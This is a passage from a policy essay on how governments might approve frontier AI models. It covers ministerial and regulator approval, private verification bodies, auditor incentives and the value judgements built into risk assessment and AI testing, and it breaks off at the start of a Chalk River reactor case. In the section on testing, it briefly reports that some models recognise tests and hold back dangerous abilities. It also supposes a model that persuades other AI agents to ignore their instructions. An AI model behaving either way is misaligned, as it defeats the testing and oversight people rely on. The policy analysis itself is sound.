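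A council may approve the building anyway, because it also has to consider the need for homes and jobs. Under government guidance, a council that plans to do this should give the HSE 21 days' notice. The HSE can then ask ministers to take over the application, but it does so only in exceptional cases, so the council makes the final decision in most disagreements.

This route depends on the regulator getting notice before its advice is overridden. In 2008 Wolverhampton's council approved four blocks of student flats near a liquefied gas depot, against the advice of the Health and Safety Executive and without warning it first. By the time the courts considered the case, the developer had finished three of the blocks. In 2012 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the council could take into account the compensation it would owe when deciding whether to revoke permission. An AI regulator would similarly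 need notice before a model's release, because withdrawing a model that businesses already use is expensive, and withdrawing one that thieves have copied may be impossible.

The Environment Agency's published results on its flooding advice show how often planners disregard specialists. In 2020–21 the agency advised on around 7,000 applications and initially objected to about 2,500 (Environment Agency, *Planning for flood resilient places*, 2021). Where it knew the outcome, councils had followed its advice in more than 97 per cent of cases, but they approved at least 600 homes against it. In 2024–25 they approved 301 homes against its advice, bringing the total since April 2016 to 2,950 (Environment Agency, *How to use the list of planning objections*).

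The rate has barely changed in over a decade. A ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs* gives yearly figures between 95 and 97 per cent from 2009–10 to 2018–19. Councils seem to depart from the advice mostly on small schemes, since the exceptions make up nearly 4 per cent of applications but less than 1 per cent of homes.

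The agency knows the outcome of only about 68 per cent of applications. If councils treated the rest in the same way, they approved about 4,300 homes against its advice, not 2,950. However, the London Borough of Richmond upon Thames' *Environment Agency Consultations 2016-2022* (2023) points out that the published list shows the agency's initial objections but not its later comments. A developer may have raised the floors or moved the houses in the meantime. In many of the decisions counted as following the advice, the specialists and the developer may have settled the matter this way before the council voted.

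Purely advisory findings can therefore carry great weight, at least where the advice is routine and public and ministers can step in on the largest disputes. AI approval would involve far fewer decisions. English councils decide thousands of cases, most of them minor, so a 4 per cent rate of departure does limited damage. A government might approve twenty frontier models a year. If it followed the regulator on all but one, its compliance rate would be 95 per cent, but the exception might be the most dangerous model of the year.

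### What planning bodies can judge about AI

Planning bodies deciding on a data centre can judge whether the local grid has enough electricity, where the cooling water will come from, how much noise the site will make and whether the building belongs on open countryside. Ministers can overrule them, as they did in 2025, when the British government approved a data centre at Abbots Langley, in Hertfordshire, that the local council had refused in order to protect the green belt.

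A planner can't judge from any of this whether a model is safe. A data centre takes years to build and may serve hundreds of customers, and the models it will eventually train don't exist when the council votes. A developer that fails to get permission in one place can train the same model in another country and sell it to the same users. In England, planning conditions must be relevant to planning, so a council would struggle to defend a condition that required safety tests for any model trained on the site.

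A council that refused data centres out of fear of AI would delay safe and unsafe models alike. Planning applications could still help an AI regulator in a smaller way, by showing where companies intend to put large amounts of computing power. The regulator could then ask those companies what they plan to train there.

The political part of the decision on a model would therefore have to belong to a minister or to parliament. It is less clear what question they should decide. A nuclear plant occupies a particular place and leaves waste that lasts thousands of years, so it makes sense to ask the neighbours and the country whether they want it. Governments do not usually ask whether the public wants new software. Medicines, the usual comparison for AI, generally need only a judgement that their benefits outweigh their risks.

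A statute could require a minister's approval as well as the regulator's only for models that could affect a country's security or replace large numbers of workers, and let the regulator decide alone on the rest. Even then, a test as broad as "the overall good of society" would let the minister refuse a model for almost any reason, including a quarrel with its developer. The statute could instead list the permitted grounds for refusal, such as a threat to an ally or to the electricity supply, and a court could check that the minister had used one of them.

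### Delay, deadlock and blame

Two approvals can take longer than one, but in the nuclear cases the technical work took most of the time. STUK needed more than four and a half years to review Posiva's application, and the government decided less than three months later. At Forsmark, the authority and the court took nearly seven years, and the government then took four more, partly to obtain the evidence the court wanted.

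An AI developer could not wait so long, because a rival might replace its model within months. The two reviews could run at the same time, as they partly did at Sizewell. If each took 30 days, the developer would wait 30 days instead of 60. But the minister would have to start reviewing defence and employment issues before knowing whether the model was safe, and some of that work would be wasted when the regulator refused approval.

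When the two bodies disagree under double-key approval, the model stays off the market. The rule therefore favours the status quo, which may not be safe. While Sweden considered the Forsmark repository, its spent nuclear fuel remained in interim storage. Refusing a new AI model could likewise leave hospitals using an older one with weaker safeguards, or without a tool for finding flaws in their software.

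The bias towards refusal also helps anyone who wants to stop a release, such as a company hoping to delay a rival, because they need to persuade only one of the two bodies. Double-key approval would not have prevented the Fable 5 suspension, since a minister with a key could have refused the model openly. The developer would at least have known before launch that it needed the minister's consent. The law would also have to specify who can withdraw a model after approval. If both bodies must consent to continued use, either can end it at any time, and customers may hesitate to build anything important on the model. If both must consent to withdrawal, a minister could keep a model in use after the regulator had found it dangerous, which the two keys were meant to prevent.

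Sharing a decision can make both bodies careless, because each expects the other to catch its mistakes. In the earlier example, if the regulator relaxed and cleared 20 per cent of unsafe models instead of 10, the public would still be safer than before, because both bodies would approve only 6 per cent. The benefit would disappear once the regulator cleared a third of unsafe models. If the minister didn't check safety at all and refused a fifth of models for other reasons, the benefit would disappear once the regulator cleared 12.5 per cent.

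After an accident, the minister can correctly say that the regulator cleared the model, and the regulator can correctly say that the minister chose to release it. Giving each body a separate question to answer reduces this problem, because an inquiry can ask whether the safety finding was reasonable and whether the minister had good grounds for wanting the model. This helps less when the regulator clears a model despite reporting a serious but uncertain danger. The minister then has to decide whether to treat the warning as part of the safety question, which the regulator has already answered, or as a reason to refuse.

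## The view that approval should not rest with government

Some critics of government approval believe that political pressure will influence any official approver, however carefully a statute protects it. Many of them would have private specialists test AI models and leave politicians to decide what to do about the results. Others would let developers release models without permission, and rely on voluntary certification and lawsuits to keep developers careful.

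### How independent verification would work

The private assessors, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), would need a government licence. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) shows that the licensing authority varies. In Connecticut it is the consumer protection department, while a federal discussion draft would give the job to CAISI. Under an Ohio bill it would be the state's attorney general, who could revoke a licence if an IVO lost its independence from the AI industry or let its methods become obsolete.

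Developers mostly choose and pay their own outside assessors. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place evaluators inside their companies and give them access similar to that of employees, but disputes soon arose over what the evaluators could publish.

Kalkar and colleagues propose stricter terms. An IVO would assess one version of a model for particular uses, and reassess it when the developer changed it. The developer and the licensing body would receive the full report, and the public would get a short statement of the result and its limits. An IVO could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer could not pass by withholding information. The licensing body would re-examine important assessments, any that drew credible complaints, and some chosen at random. An IVO that made serious or repeated errors would get no new work during a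 review, and could lose its licence.

Under these terms an IVO would not approve or refuse a release. Regulators, courts and insurers would decide what followed from its findings.

Illinois, Connecticut and California have passed laws on such assessments. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have a yearly independent audit of how they handle catastrophic risks. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers, but the law does not specify who will license them. Connecticut's law creates a voluntary pilot with up to five IVOs, and a company that passes can use the result to support its case in civil lawsuits. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets qualified organisations earn official IVO status, but it does not require developers to use these organisations. A companion law will require AI auditors to register with the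 state by 2029. None of these laws amounts to approval regulation. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, so a yearly audit in Illinois would cover roughly six releases, most of them already in use.

### Separating the facts from the decision

In *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, Freedman sees an opportunity in Slaughter, the ruling that lets presidents dismiss the heads of most independent agencies. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification organizations (IVOs). He argues that job protection never gave commissioners much real independence, because defying a president was always risky and cooperating brought rewards. He recommends that we stop trying to protect the political decision and "insulate the facts instead".

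CAISI and a group of competing IVOs would measure what models can do and how dangerous they are. Elected institutions would decide how much danger to accept, and when to fine a company or stop a release. The IVOs that proved best at finding risks and affordable remedies would keep their work regardless of who was president. Congress, the states and the public could all use the same findings, so no single office could suppress an unwelcome finding.

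Under Freedman's plan, the IVOs would report to CAISI, whose leaders answer to the Commerce Secretary. CAISI has published no new assessment of an American model since June, and officials could hold back the IVOs' findings in the same way unless IVOs could publish on their own authority. Freedman also overstates what the states have done when he says that Virginia has established independent verification. Virginia's law only commissions a study of whether IVOs would be useful.

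In *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, Georgetown law professor Wilf-Townsend (2026) argues more modestly that complete independence is neither possible nor desirable, because the public needs some control over such an important industry, but that private assessors would still put some distance between politicians and individual cases. A president can direct an agency every day and dismiss its head by letter. With an independent verification organisation (IVO), officials could intervene mainly when its licence came up for review, and the law could require them to follow a formal process to end the licence early.

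He expects this distance to matter more if a few companies come to dominate AI and win most government contracts, since officials and companies would then have strong reasons to trade favours. But he warns that a badly designed private system could easily be worse than a well-structured public agency. He would also leave national security reviews with the executive.

### An industry-funded standards body

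The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that polices American brokerages. The industry funds it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. A Lawfare article proposed a similar body for AI in April 2026, and Google adopted the idea in June. In July, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Google DeepMind's head, Hassabis, set out a version that several rival companies praised.

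The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would provide most of the money, because skilled testers and computing power are expensive. At first, developers would submit frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, passing them would become a condition of release in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown in development.

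Hassabis's plan would therefore end in approval regulation by a private body. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a federal agency that could block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026).

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy think a body like FINRA could work but raise five questions about its design. Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at NIST.

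| Question | Difficulty | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Companies would fund the body that judges them | Keep industry money out of writing the standards, and spend it on shared testing tools |
| National security | Some findings would be secret, and foreign spies would target the body | Give a small group security clearances, and write separate public, company and classified reports |
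| Legitimacy | Allies and the public may distrust an American industry body | Reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups |
| Access and talent | Developers decide what testers see, and they employ many of the experts | Tie multiyear funding to guaranteed access, and make evaluation a career |
| Measurement | Tests go out of date and their results are uncertain | Certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring rather than one set of scores |

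These answers mostly address the industry's influence. Politicians could still influence the body through its supervisor. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, notes that the SEC reviews FINRA's rules and keeps authority over consequential decisions. After Slaughter, a president can probably dismiss the SEC's commissioners at will.

In July, Eastland and Cook's *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* reported that the White House had its own version of the plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Unnamed sources said that White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it and that Trump had not yet seen it. Its funding and tests were still unclear. On 3 September, the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) said the plan was reportedly still under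 consideration. There has been no public sign since then that the administration has adopted or rejected it. The accord that companies signed later that month relies on auditors they hire themselves.

### Who should choose and pay the assessors

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when companies stop choosing their own auditors. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit from a private firm that they hire and pay. The rules required audit teams to get a new certificate every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

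Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to try another system. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to hire private auditors. They chose 233 at random for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one for 2009 and 2010. The new system made four changes:

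- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

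Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For soot and dust, the auditors had reported 7 per cent of readings above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59 per cent above it. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut false reports by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Better auditors joining the new system can't explain the improvement, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and the same firm reported more honestly under the new one.

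About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14.

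The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions in pollution and many stayed above the limits. Accurate findings changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. When a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, over 70 per cent of the regulator's responses were closure warnings or power cuts, compared with below 10 per cent for plants less than 50 per cent over.

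The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed, although reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people repeating the readings might eventually collude with the auditors. The regulator also cooperated, approving the changes and joining the study team, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

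Credit ratings failed in a similar way on a much larger scale. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks paid agencies to rate the securities the banks sold, and a bank that disliked one agency's rating could try another. The agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on them until the housing market collapsed. The agencies had official government designations, so a licence alone did not keep them honest. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison between an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors. Their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

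Freedman hopes that competition will reward the most rigorous IVOs. The credit agencies' record suggests that it will reward the most lenient ones if developers choose them. A developer can pay for its assessment, but someone else should pick the assessor, set the fee and decide whether to use that assessor again. Kalkar and colleagues propose collecting compulsory fees in a common fund, whose administrator would assign the work. A developer could object to an assessor with a conflict of interest but could not select a replacement. This would be a large change, since Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market in which the audited company did not hire the auditor.

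AI assessors would depend on their clients even more than Gujarat's auditors did. An audit team there could inspect up to 15 plants a year, so it might lose about 7 per cent of its work if it angered one client. An IVO that worked equally for five frontier developers would lose 20 per cent. Its accuracy would also be harder to check. A second measurement can show whether a chimney's emissions exceed a limit, but a second team testing an AI model may overlook the same danger as the first.

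Assigning assessors at random can also protect assessments from politicians, because an official who wants to help one developer cannot choose a friendly assessor for its model.

### Release without prior approval

Opponents of prior approval argue that a government could use the power to refuse a product to punish its maker. In an article on the Fable 5 suspension, the Cato Institute predicted that an agency with this power would probably drift towards serving industry, and that it would also give a government the means to hurt companies it disliked, along with their employees and investors. Cato considers the risk of retaliation particularly high with AI because people can use models to produce speech.

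Cato still wants Congress to pass a law, one that covers only significant risks and limits what officials can do. It calls approval on the FDA's model "deeply flawed", but considers the White House's informal control in some ways worse, because under a formal process officials would have to give public reasons and allow appeals. Its main complaint is therefore about unchecked discretion, which a well-drafted approval law could also restrain.

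*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) offers a more detailed alternative. Ball, then a fellow at Fathom, draws on public choice economics, which studies officials and politicians as people with interests of their own. He worries about capture by AI companies and by lawyers, teachers, doctors and media firms whose work AI threatens. A single regulator would give them all one place to lobby for protection, such as a rule that a licensed professional must review an AI system's work. Ball thinks legislatures should settle these conflicts openly.

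He also doubts that Congress would fund a government regulator properly. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau was short of money and modern computers even though both parties supported its work on AI chips.

Under Ball's proposal, a government commission would license several competing private bodies to write safety standards and certify developers. Developers that chose to join would be audited yearly. In return, nobody could sue them under tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, over damage that customers caused by misusing their models. The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent developers, or harm from a developer's own use of a model. If a private body ignored violations, the commission could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose protection, which would give developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers.

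A developer that stayed out could still release its models, but people harmed by them could sue under ordinary tort law. Liability appeals to people who distrust official approval because it makes companies pay for harm without requiring an official to predict it, and no minister decides the case.

Ball nevertheless argues against liability as the main way to govern frontier development. Judges and juries with no expertise in AI would write the first standards, and victims often sue the richest company involved rather than the one most at fault. Only about half the money awarded in American tort cases reaches the victims. Ball also compares AI with the telephone network, whose owner does not have to compensate victims of phone fraud.

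Ball's scheme still needs the threat of lawsuits to persuade developers to join. A developer with a 2 per cent chance each year of owing $1 billion has an expected annual loss of $20 million, so it should be willing to pay up to that amount each year for certification. The threat is weaker for the worst disasters, because a company worth $50 billion that caused $1 trillion of damage could pay only a twentieth of it. The company would therefore have too little reason to prevent such harm, and money could not make up for any deaths. Ball suggests that the legal protection could weaken or end when damage exceeds a threshold, such as $500 million. That would restore some of the incentive, but only up to what the company could pay.

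Politics could enter Ball's scheme through the commission, which would include senior officials and people appointed by the president and Congress. He would give it narrow powers and have it judge applicants mainly on technical ability. But a government that disliked one developer could still revoke its certifier's licence, and every other company that used the same certifier would lose protection too.

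### What a government could still do

A private certificate would not have kept Fable 5 on the market, because the Commerce Department acted under export law, which would have applied whatever an outside assessor had found. A reader commenting on Freedman's article asked why an administration would honour a measurement it disliked when it had already overridden the developer's assessment. The reader added that law and liability support the independence of financial auditors, whereas Freedman relies on the credibility IVOs would earn.

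A government could also ignore a warning. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill now before Congress, an IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could do nothing. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) objects that the bill does not require anyone to decide before release whether a model should reach the public. Sexton adds that private assessors would have more trouble than an agency getting classified information. Officials could therefore dismiss an IVO's finding by saying that classified evidence contradicted it.

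Defenders of private assessment can reply that official approval offers no better protection. The government had reportedly approved Fable 5 before its launch, but Commerce suspended it three days later. Any approval system, public or private, would need a separate law to limit the use of export controls and similar powers. Cato's request to Congress addresses this problem directly, but the IVO proposals mostly do not.

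Wilf-Townsend replies that outside findings would make such powers harder to abuse. In June the public had to choose between evidence the government would not disclose and the account of a company defending its product. An independent assessment would have given legislators and foreign governments something else to judge by. But many outside experts publicly supported Anthropic, and it is hard to tell whether they influenced Commerce's decision to lift the controls.

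Freedman would also let states act on findings that federal officials ignored. A state might restrict a model that those officials had wrongly left on sale, at least within its borders, but it could not lift a wrongful federal block. Congress could remove this check, and the federal discussion draft under which CAISI would license IVOs would also override some state AI laws.

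## Whether safety findings can be separated from political judgement

Freedman would insulate the facts about AI models from politics and leave elected institutions to act on those facts. Some defenders of political control would have the regulator publish a finding and the minister sign a separate decision. Both plans assume that people can distinguish a finding from a political choice.

### Risk assessment and risk management

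American regulators faced this problem with toxic chemicals in the 1970s. Critics suspected that officials' estimates of how dangerous a substance was depended partly on whether they wanted to regulate it. Congress asked for a study of whether a separate body should make the estimates, and a National Research Council committee responded with *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983).

The committee distinguished risk assessment from risk management. Risk assessment uses the available facts to estimate how a hazard affects people's health. Risk management weighs the possible responses, combining that estimate with engineering, economic, social and political concerns. For an AI model, risk assessment would produce the safety finding, and risk management would produce the approval decision. The US Environmental Protection Agency says in *The History of Risk at EPA* that it has built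 the committee's principles into its work.

The committee did not think assessment was purely scientific. It found that an assessor may have to choose how to interpret incomplete evidence at 25 points when deciding whether a chemical is hazardous, and at 13 more when estimating the effect of a dose. For example, an assessor might have to decide whether to count benign tumours in laboratory animals as evidence of cancer. These choices can greatly change the result. Scientists had used three mathematical models to estimate the dose of one chemical that would give cancer to one rat in a million, and the highest estimate was 90 times the lowest.

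The committee called these choices "risk assessment policy". It warned that assessors might pick cautious methods for chemicals their agency wanted to regulate and lenient ones for the rest. Yet it advised against moving assessment to a separate organisation. It saw no clear advantage in any of the arrangements it compared, though the comparison was rough because the agencies differed so much. It also feared that separate assessors would be less responsive to regulators' needs.

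The committee instead wanted outside scientists to review major assessments, and assessors to explain in writing why they had chosen each method. It also proposed guidelines to settle common choices before individual cases arose. On this reasoning, AI testing would still involve policy choices even if CAISI or a private verifier ran the tests and a minister made the decision.

### How much evidence is enough

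Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner (1953) argues in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that this judgement depends on how bad a mistake would be. People would want much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

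One objection is that scientists could report only a probability and let somebody else decide whether it is high enough. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability has already judged the evidence good enough to accept a hypothesis about what that probability is. Some philosophers still think the objection succeeds. Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, argues that Rudner's conclusion holds for scientists who advise governments, partly because they have to communicate their results in a particular form. For example, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets developers describe a risk with a word such as "moderate" or "critical", according to Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. An assessor who is unsure which word fits has to consider which mistake would be worse.

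Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, finds the same kind of judgement at a much earlier stage of research. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats that had received dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver for the original study, again in 1980 for the Environmental Protection Agency and again in 1990 for the paper industry, and counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven pathologists on the 1990 panel settled disputed slides by majority vote. Their reassessment led Maine to relax its dioxin rules.

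A pathologist who treats every borderline growth as harmless will tend to understate the danger to the public, but may impose needless costs on industry by treating them all as cancers. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have solved this, because they could have recognised the higher doses from the visible damage to the livers.

Scientists also disagreed about whether dioxin had a safe dose. Countries that assumed a safe dose existed set limits about 100 times higher than countries, such as the United States, that assumed there was none. The rat study could not settle the question because, with 50 rats in each group, it was too small to detect a dose that gave cancer to one extra animal in a hundred.

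Douglas's 1998 dissertation, *The Use of Science in Policy-Making*, concludes that nobody can claim risk assessment is free of values. Douglas argues that values may affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but that wanting a chemical to be safe is no reason to believe it is. Values also matter little when a mistake is very unlikely or would harm nobody. Inductive risk therefore gives a minister good grounds to ask which assumptions the specialists made, but not to change an estimate because it is unwelcome.

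### An invented example

Suppose a new model would bring benefits worth $50 million a year, but a regulator estimates a 2 per cent chance each year that it will enable an attack costing $1 billion. The evidence is thin, so the regulator gives a range of 0.5 to 6 per cent.

| Estimate | Yearly chance of attack | Expected loss | Benefit minus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5% | $5 million | $45 million |
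| Central | 2% | $20 million | $30 million |
| High | 6% | $60 million | −$10 million |

A minister who relies on the central estimate will approve the model and one who relies on the high estimate will refuse it, even if both accept every figure in the finding. They disagree only about how to treat uncertainty. If 2 per cent is the average of the chances the regulator considers possible, weighted by plausibility, a minister who cares only about average results can ignore the range. A more cautious minister might think a government should guard against the higher figure, especially if the victims of an attack would get few of the model's benefits.

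The specialists could settle this disagreement without either minister noticing. The expected benefits and harms of release are equal at a 5 per cent chance of attack. If the specialists had reported a narrower range, with less confidence that it contained the true figure, its upper end might have been 4 per cent, and both ministers would have released the model. If the specialists had reported only that the model was "safe", the ministers could not have seen from the finding that it depended on a choice of confidence level.

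More testing might also narrow the range. If it showed that the chance really was between 1 and 4 per cent, the two ministers would agree for a better reason.

### Where judgement enters AI tests

Testers first have to decide what to look for. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) adopts a definition of risk that refers to harm to "something that humans value". A team that tests whether a model helps with cyberattacks, but not whether it discriminates, has therefore made a choice about values.

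Testers also have to decide whose behaviour to imitate. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compared two common sets of test prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. They may be good imitations of what attackers type, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could confirm this.

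The amount of testing needed depends on the harm a mistake would do, and Kaur gives a formula for this. Suppose a regulator initially thinks a model is equally likely to be risky, giving harmful answers to 1 prompt in 100, or acceptable, giving them to 1 in 200. Each harmless answer makes it slightly less likely that the model is risky. If releasing a risky model would do 100 times as much harm as delaying an acceptable one, the regulator should wait until the odds that the model is risky have fallen to 1 to 100, which takes 915 harmless answers with no harmful ones. If it would do only ten times as much harm, 458 are enough.

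| Cost of a wrong release compared with a needless delay | Risky model gives harmful answers to 1 prompt in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| 100 times | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. The true requirement is probably higher than these figures, because they treat each prompt as a separate trial, and test writers often produce many variations on the same prompt. Testers cannot derive the ratio between the two costs from statistics. If nobody gives them a ratio, their choice of how many prompts to run will imply one.

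Safety findings also depend on how hard testers try. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) quotes a definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Testers therefore have to draw the ability out, for example by rewording requests or giving the model better tools, and a team that gives up early may wrongly report that a dangerous ability is absent. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating test results as lower bounds and leaving a safety margin. How long to keep trying and how wide to make the margin again depend on how bad it would be to miss a dangerous ability.

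Some models can also tell a test from real use and change their behaviour, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). When such a model fails a test of a dangerous ability, it may lack the ability or be holding back. Kaur suggests measuring how well a testing method works by trying it on a model already known to have the ability. But a method that succeeds on that model may fail on one that recognises the test, so a clean result deserves less weight than the formula gives it, and testers have to judge how much less.

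Tests often end without a clear answer. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests "could not rule out" meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons, according to a passage from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* quoted by Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site. The tests had not shown that the models would give such help, but the developers treated the remaining doubt as a reason for caution. Others might have seen the same results as a lack of evidence of danger.

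A rule about the burden of proof would settle cases where test results are inconclusive. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) contrasts two proposals. Righetti wants tests that would clearly persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous, while Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence of safety. Given the same results, a regulator might have to approve a model under the first approach and refuse it under the second.

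Finally, somebody has to set the threshold that a model must not cross. Ziosi and colleagues find that AI companies mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, which is only a rough guide to the harm it will cause. The harm also depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well their targets can defend themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer at 4 per cent for how it set its risk tolerance, partly because the developer ruled out "severe harm" without defining it.

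Many companies measure how much risk a model adds to what already exists, as Anthropic did when it defended Fable 5. Their baselines differ and include human performance, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. Risk can grow unnoticed if the baseline moves. If a regulator allowed each release to add 10 per cent to the risk of the one before, six releases could raise the total by 77 per cent without breaking the rule.

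### Fixing the tolerated risk in advance

The main remedy is for politicians to set a limit on acceptable risk before any particular case arises, and for specialists to judge whether each model stays within it. A minister who wanted to help one developer would then have to change the limit for all developers, and specialists would have less room to apply their own attitudes to risk. US fisheries law divides decisions about catches in roughly this way.

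Other safety regulators already use fixed numerical limits. Ziosi and colleagues cite a US aviation standard under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In British nuclear regulation, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, while one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. These standards show that specialists can apply a limit set in advance. But they come from the regulators' own documents, so they aren't evidence that elected politicians are willing to choose the numbers.

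In May 2024, 27 countries and the EU announced they would define thresholds for intolerable AI risks before the next international summit, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Ziosi and colleagues wrote in 2026 that companies' own capability thresholds were still the usual practice.

A numerical limit alone would leave much of the political choice with specialists. In the invented example, a law that tolerated a yearly chance of up to 5 per cent would not settle whether to release the model, because the central estimate is below the limit and the high estimate is above it. The law would also have to specify which estimate counts and how confident the specialists must be in their range. Guidelines like those the National Research Council proposed could cover the remaining choices, such as the minimum testing effort and what to do when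 results are inconclusive. The EU's code calls for a safety margin to allow for weak testing, later improvements to a model and safeguards that fail, but somebody still has to decide its size.

This remedy works best for familiar harms that happen often enough to measure, such as a model giving usable instructions for a common type of fraud. Once politicians have stated how much worse a wrong release is than a needless delay, specialists can use Kaur's formula to work out how many tests they need.

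A fixed limit works less well for rare catastrophes. If a risky model gave a harmful answer to only 1 prompt in 100,000, the stricter standard in the table would require testing more than 920,000 prompts, while Kaur assumes that no more than 100,000 is practical. Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of a rare accident by working out how failures of individual parts could combine. AI specialists are beginning to adapt such methods but have little historical data, so they may have to rely on expert opinion. The experts would then have to decide how cautious to be, which the fixed limit was supposed to prevent.

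A limit on risk also ignores benefits. If the model in the invented example were worth $100 million a year, its benefits would exceed the expected loss even on the high estimate, but a rule that applied a 5 per cent limit to that estimate would still bar it. Politicians could write a formula that included benefits, but they would have to put a price on harms that are hard to measure, such as the loss of privacy. They might reasonably prefer a simple limit and accept that it will sometimes keep a valuable model off the market.

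### Dangers without a tolerance

Politicians cannot set a specific limit for a danger nobody has thought of. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that people often discover a model's unexpected abilities only after its release. Suppose testers found that a new model could persuade other companies' AI agents to ignore their instructions, but the law set limits only for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Whether the specialists cleared the model or refused it, they would be deciding for themselves how much of this new risk the public should bear.

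Politicians could leave fewer gaps by setting limits on harms, such as deaths or financial losses, instead of on particular AI abilities. A limit on financial losses would cover fraud committed through hijacked AI agents, even if nobody had foreseen the method. But the specialists would have no past cases from which to estimate how likely such fraud is. A limit on deaths or financial losses would also miss other harms, such as a gradual loss of trust in what people read.

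The law could instead require the regulator to refer new dangers to a minister or parliament. The regulator would hold the model back for a short, fixed period and publish its findings, and the politicians would set a tolerance for the danger that applied to that model and all later ones. Because one company would be waiting for their decision, they would face the pressure from developers that a limit set in advance is meant to avoid, although a lenient decision would also apply to that company's rivals.

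## What happened when politicians overrode technical findings

The best-documented overrides ended in a lawsuit or a public inquiry, so they are probably worse than average. If a minister rejects a finding and nothing goes wrong, perhaps nobody will investigate. Fisheries partly avoid this problem because ministers set catch limits every year and the scientific advice is published, so researchers can count how often the limits differ from the advice.

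### The Chalk River reactor

The National Research Universal reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, opened in 1957. Fifty years later it still supplied much of the world's medical isotopes, the radioactive materials doctors use to diagnose heart disease and cancer. The federal government owned the reactor's operator, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL).

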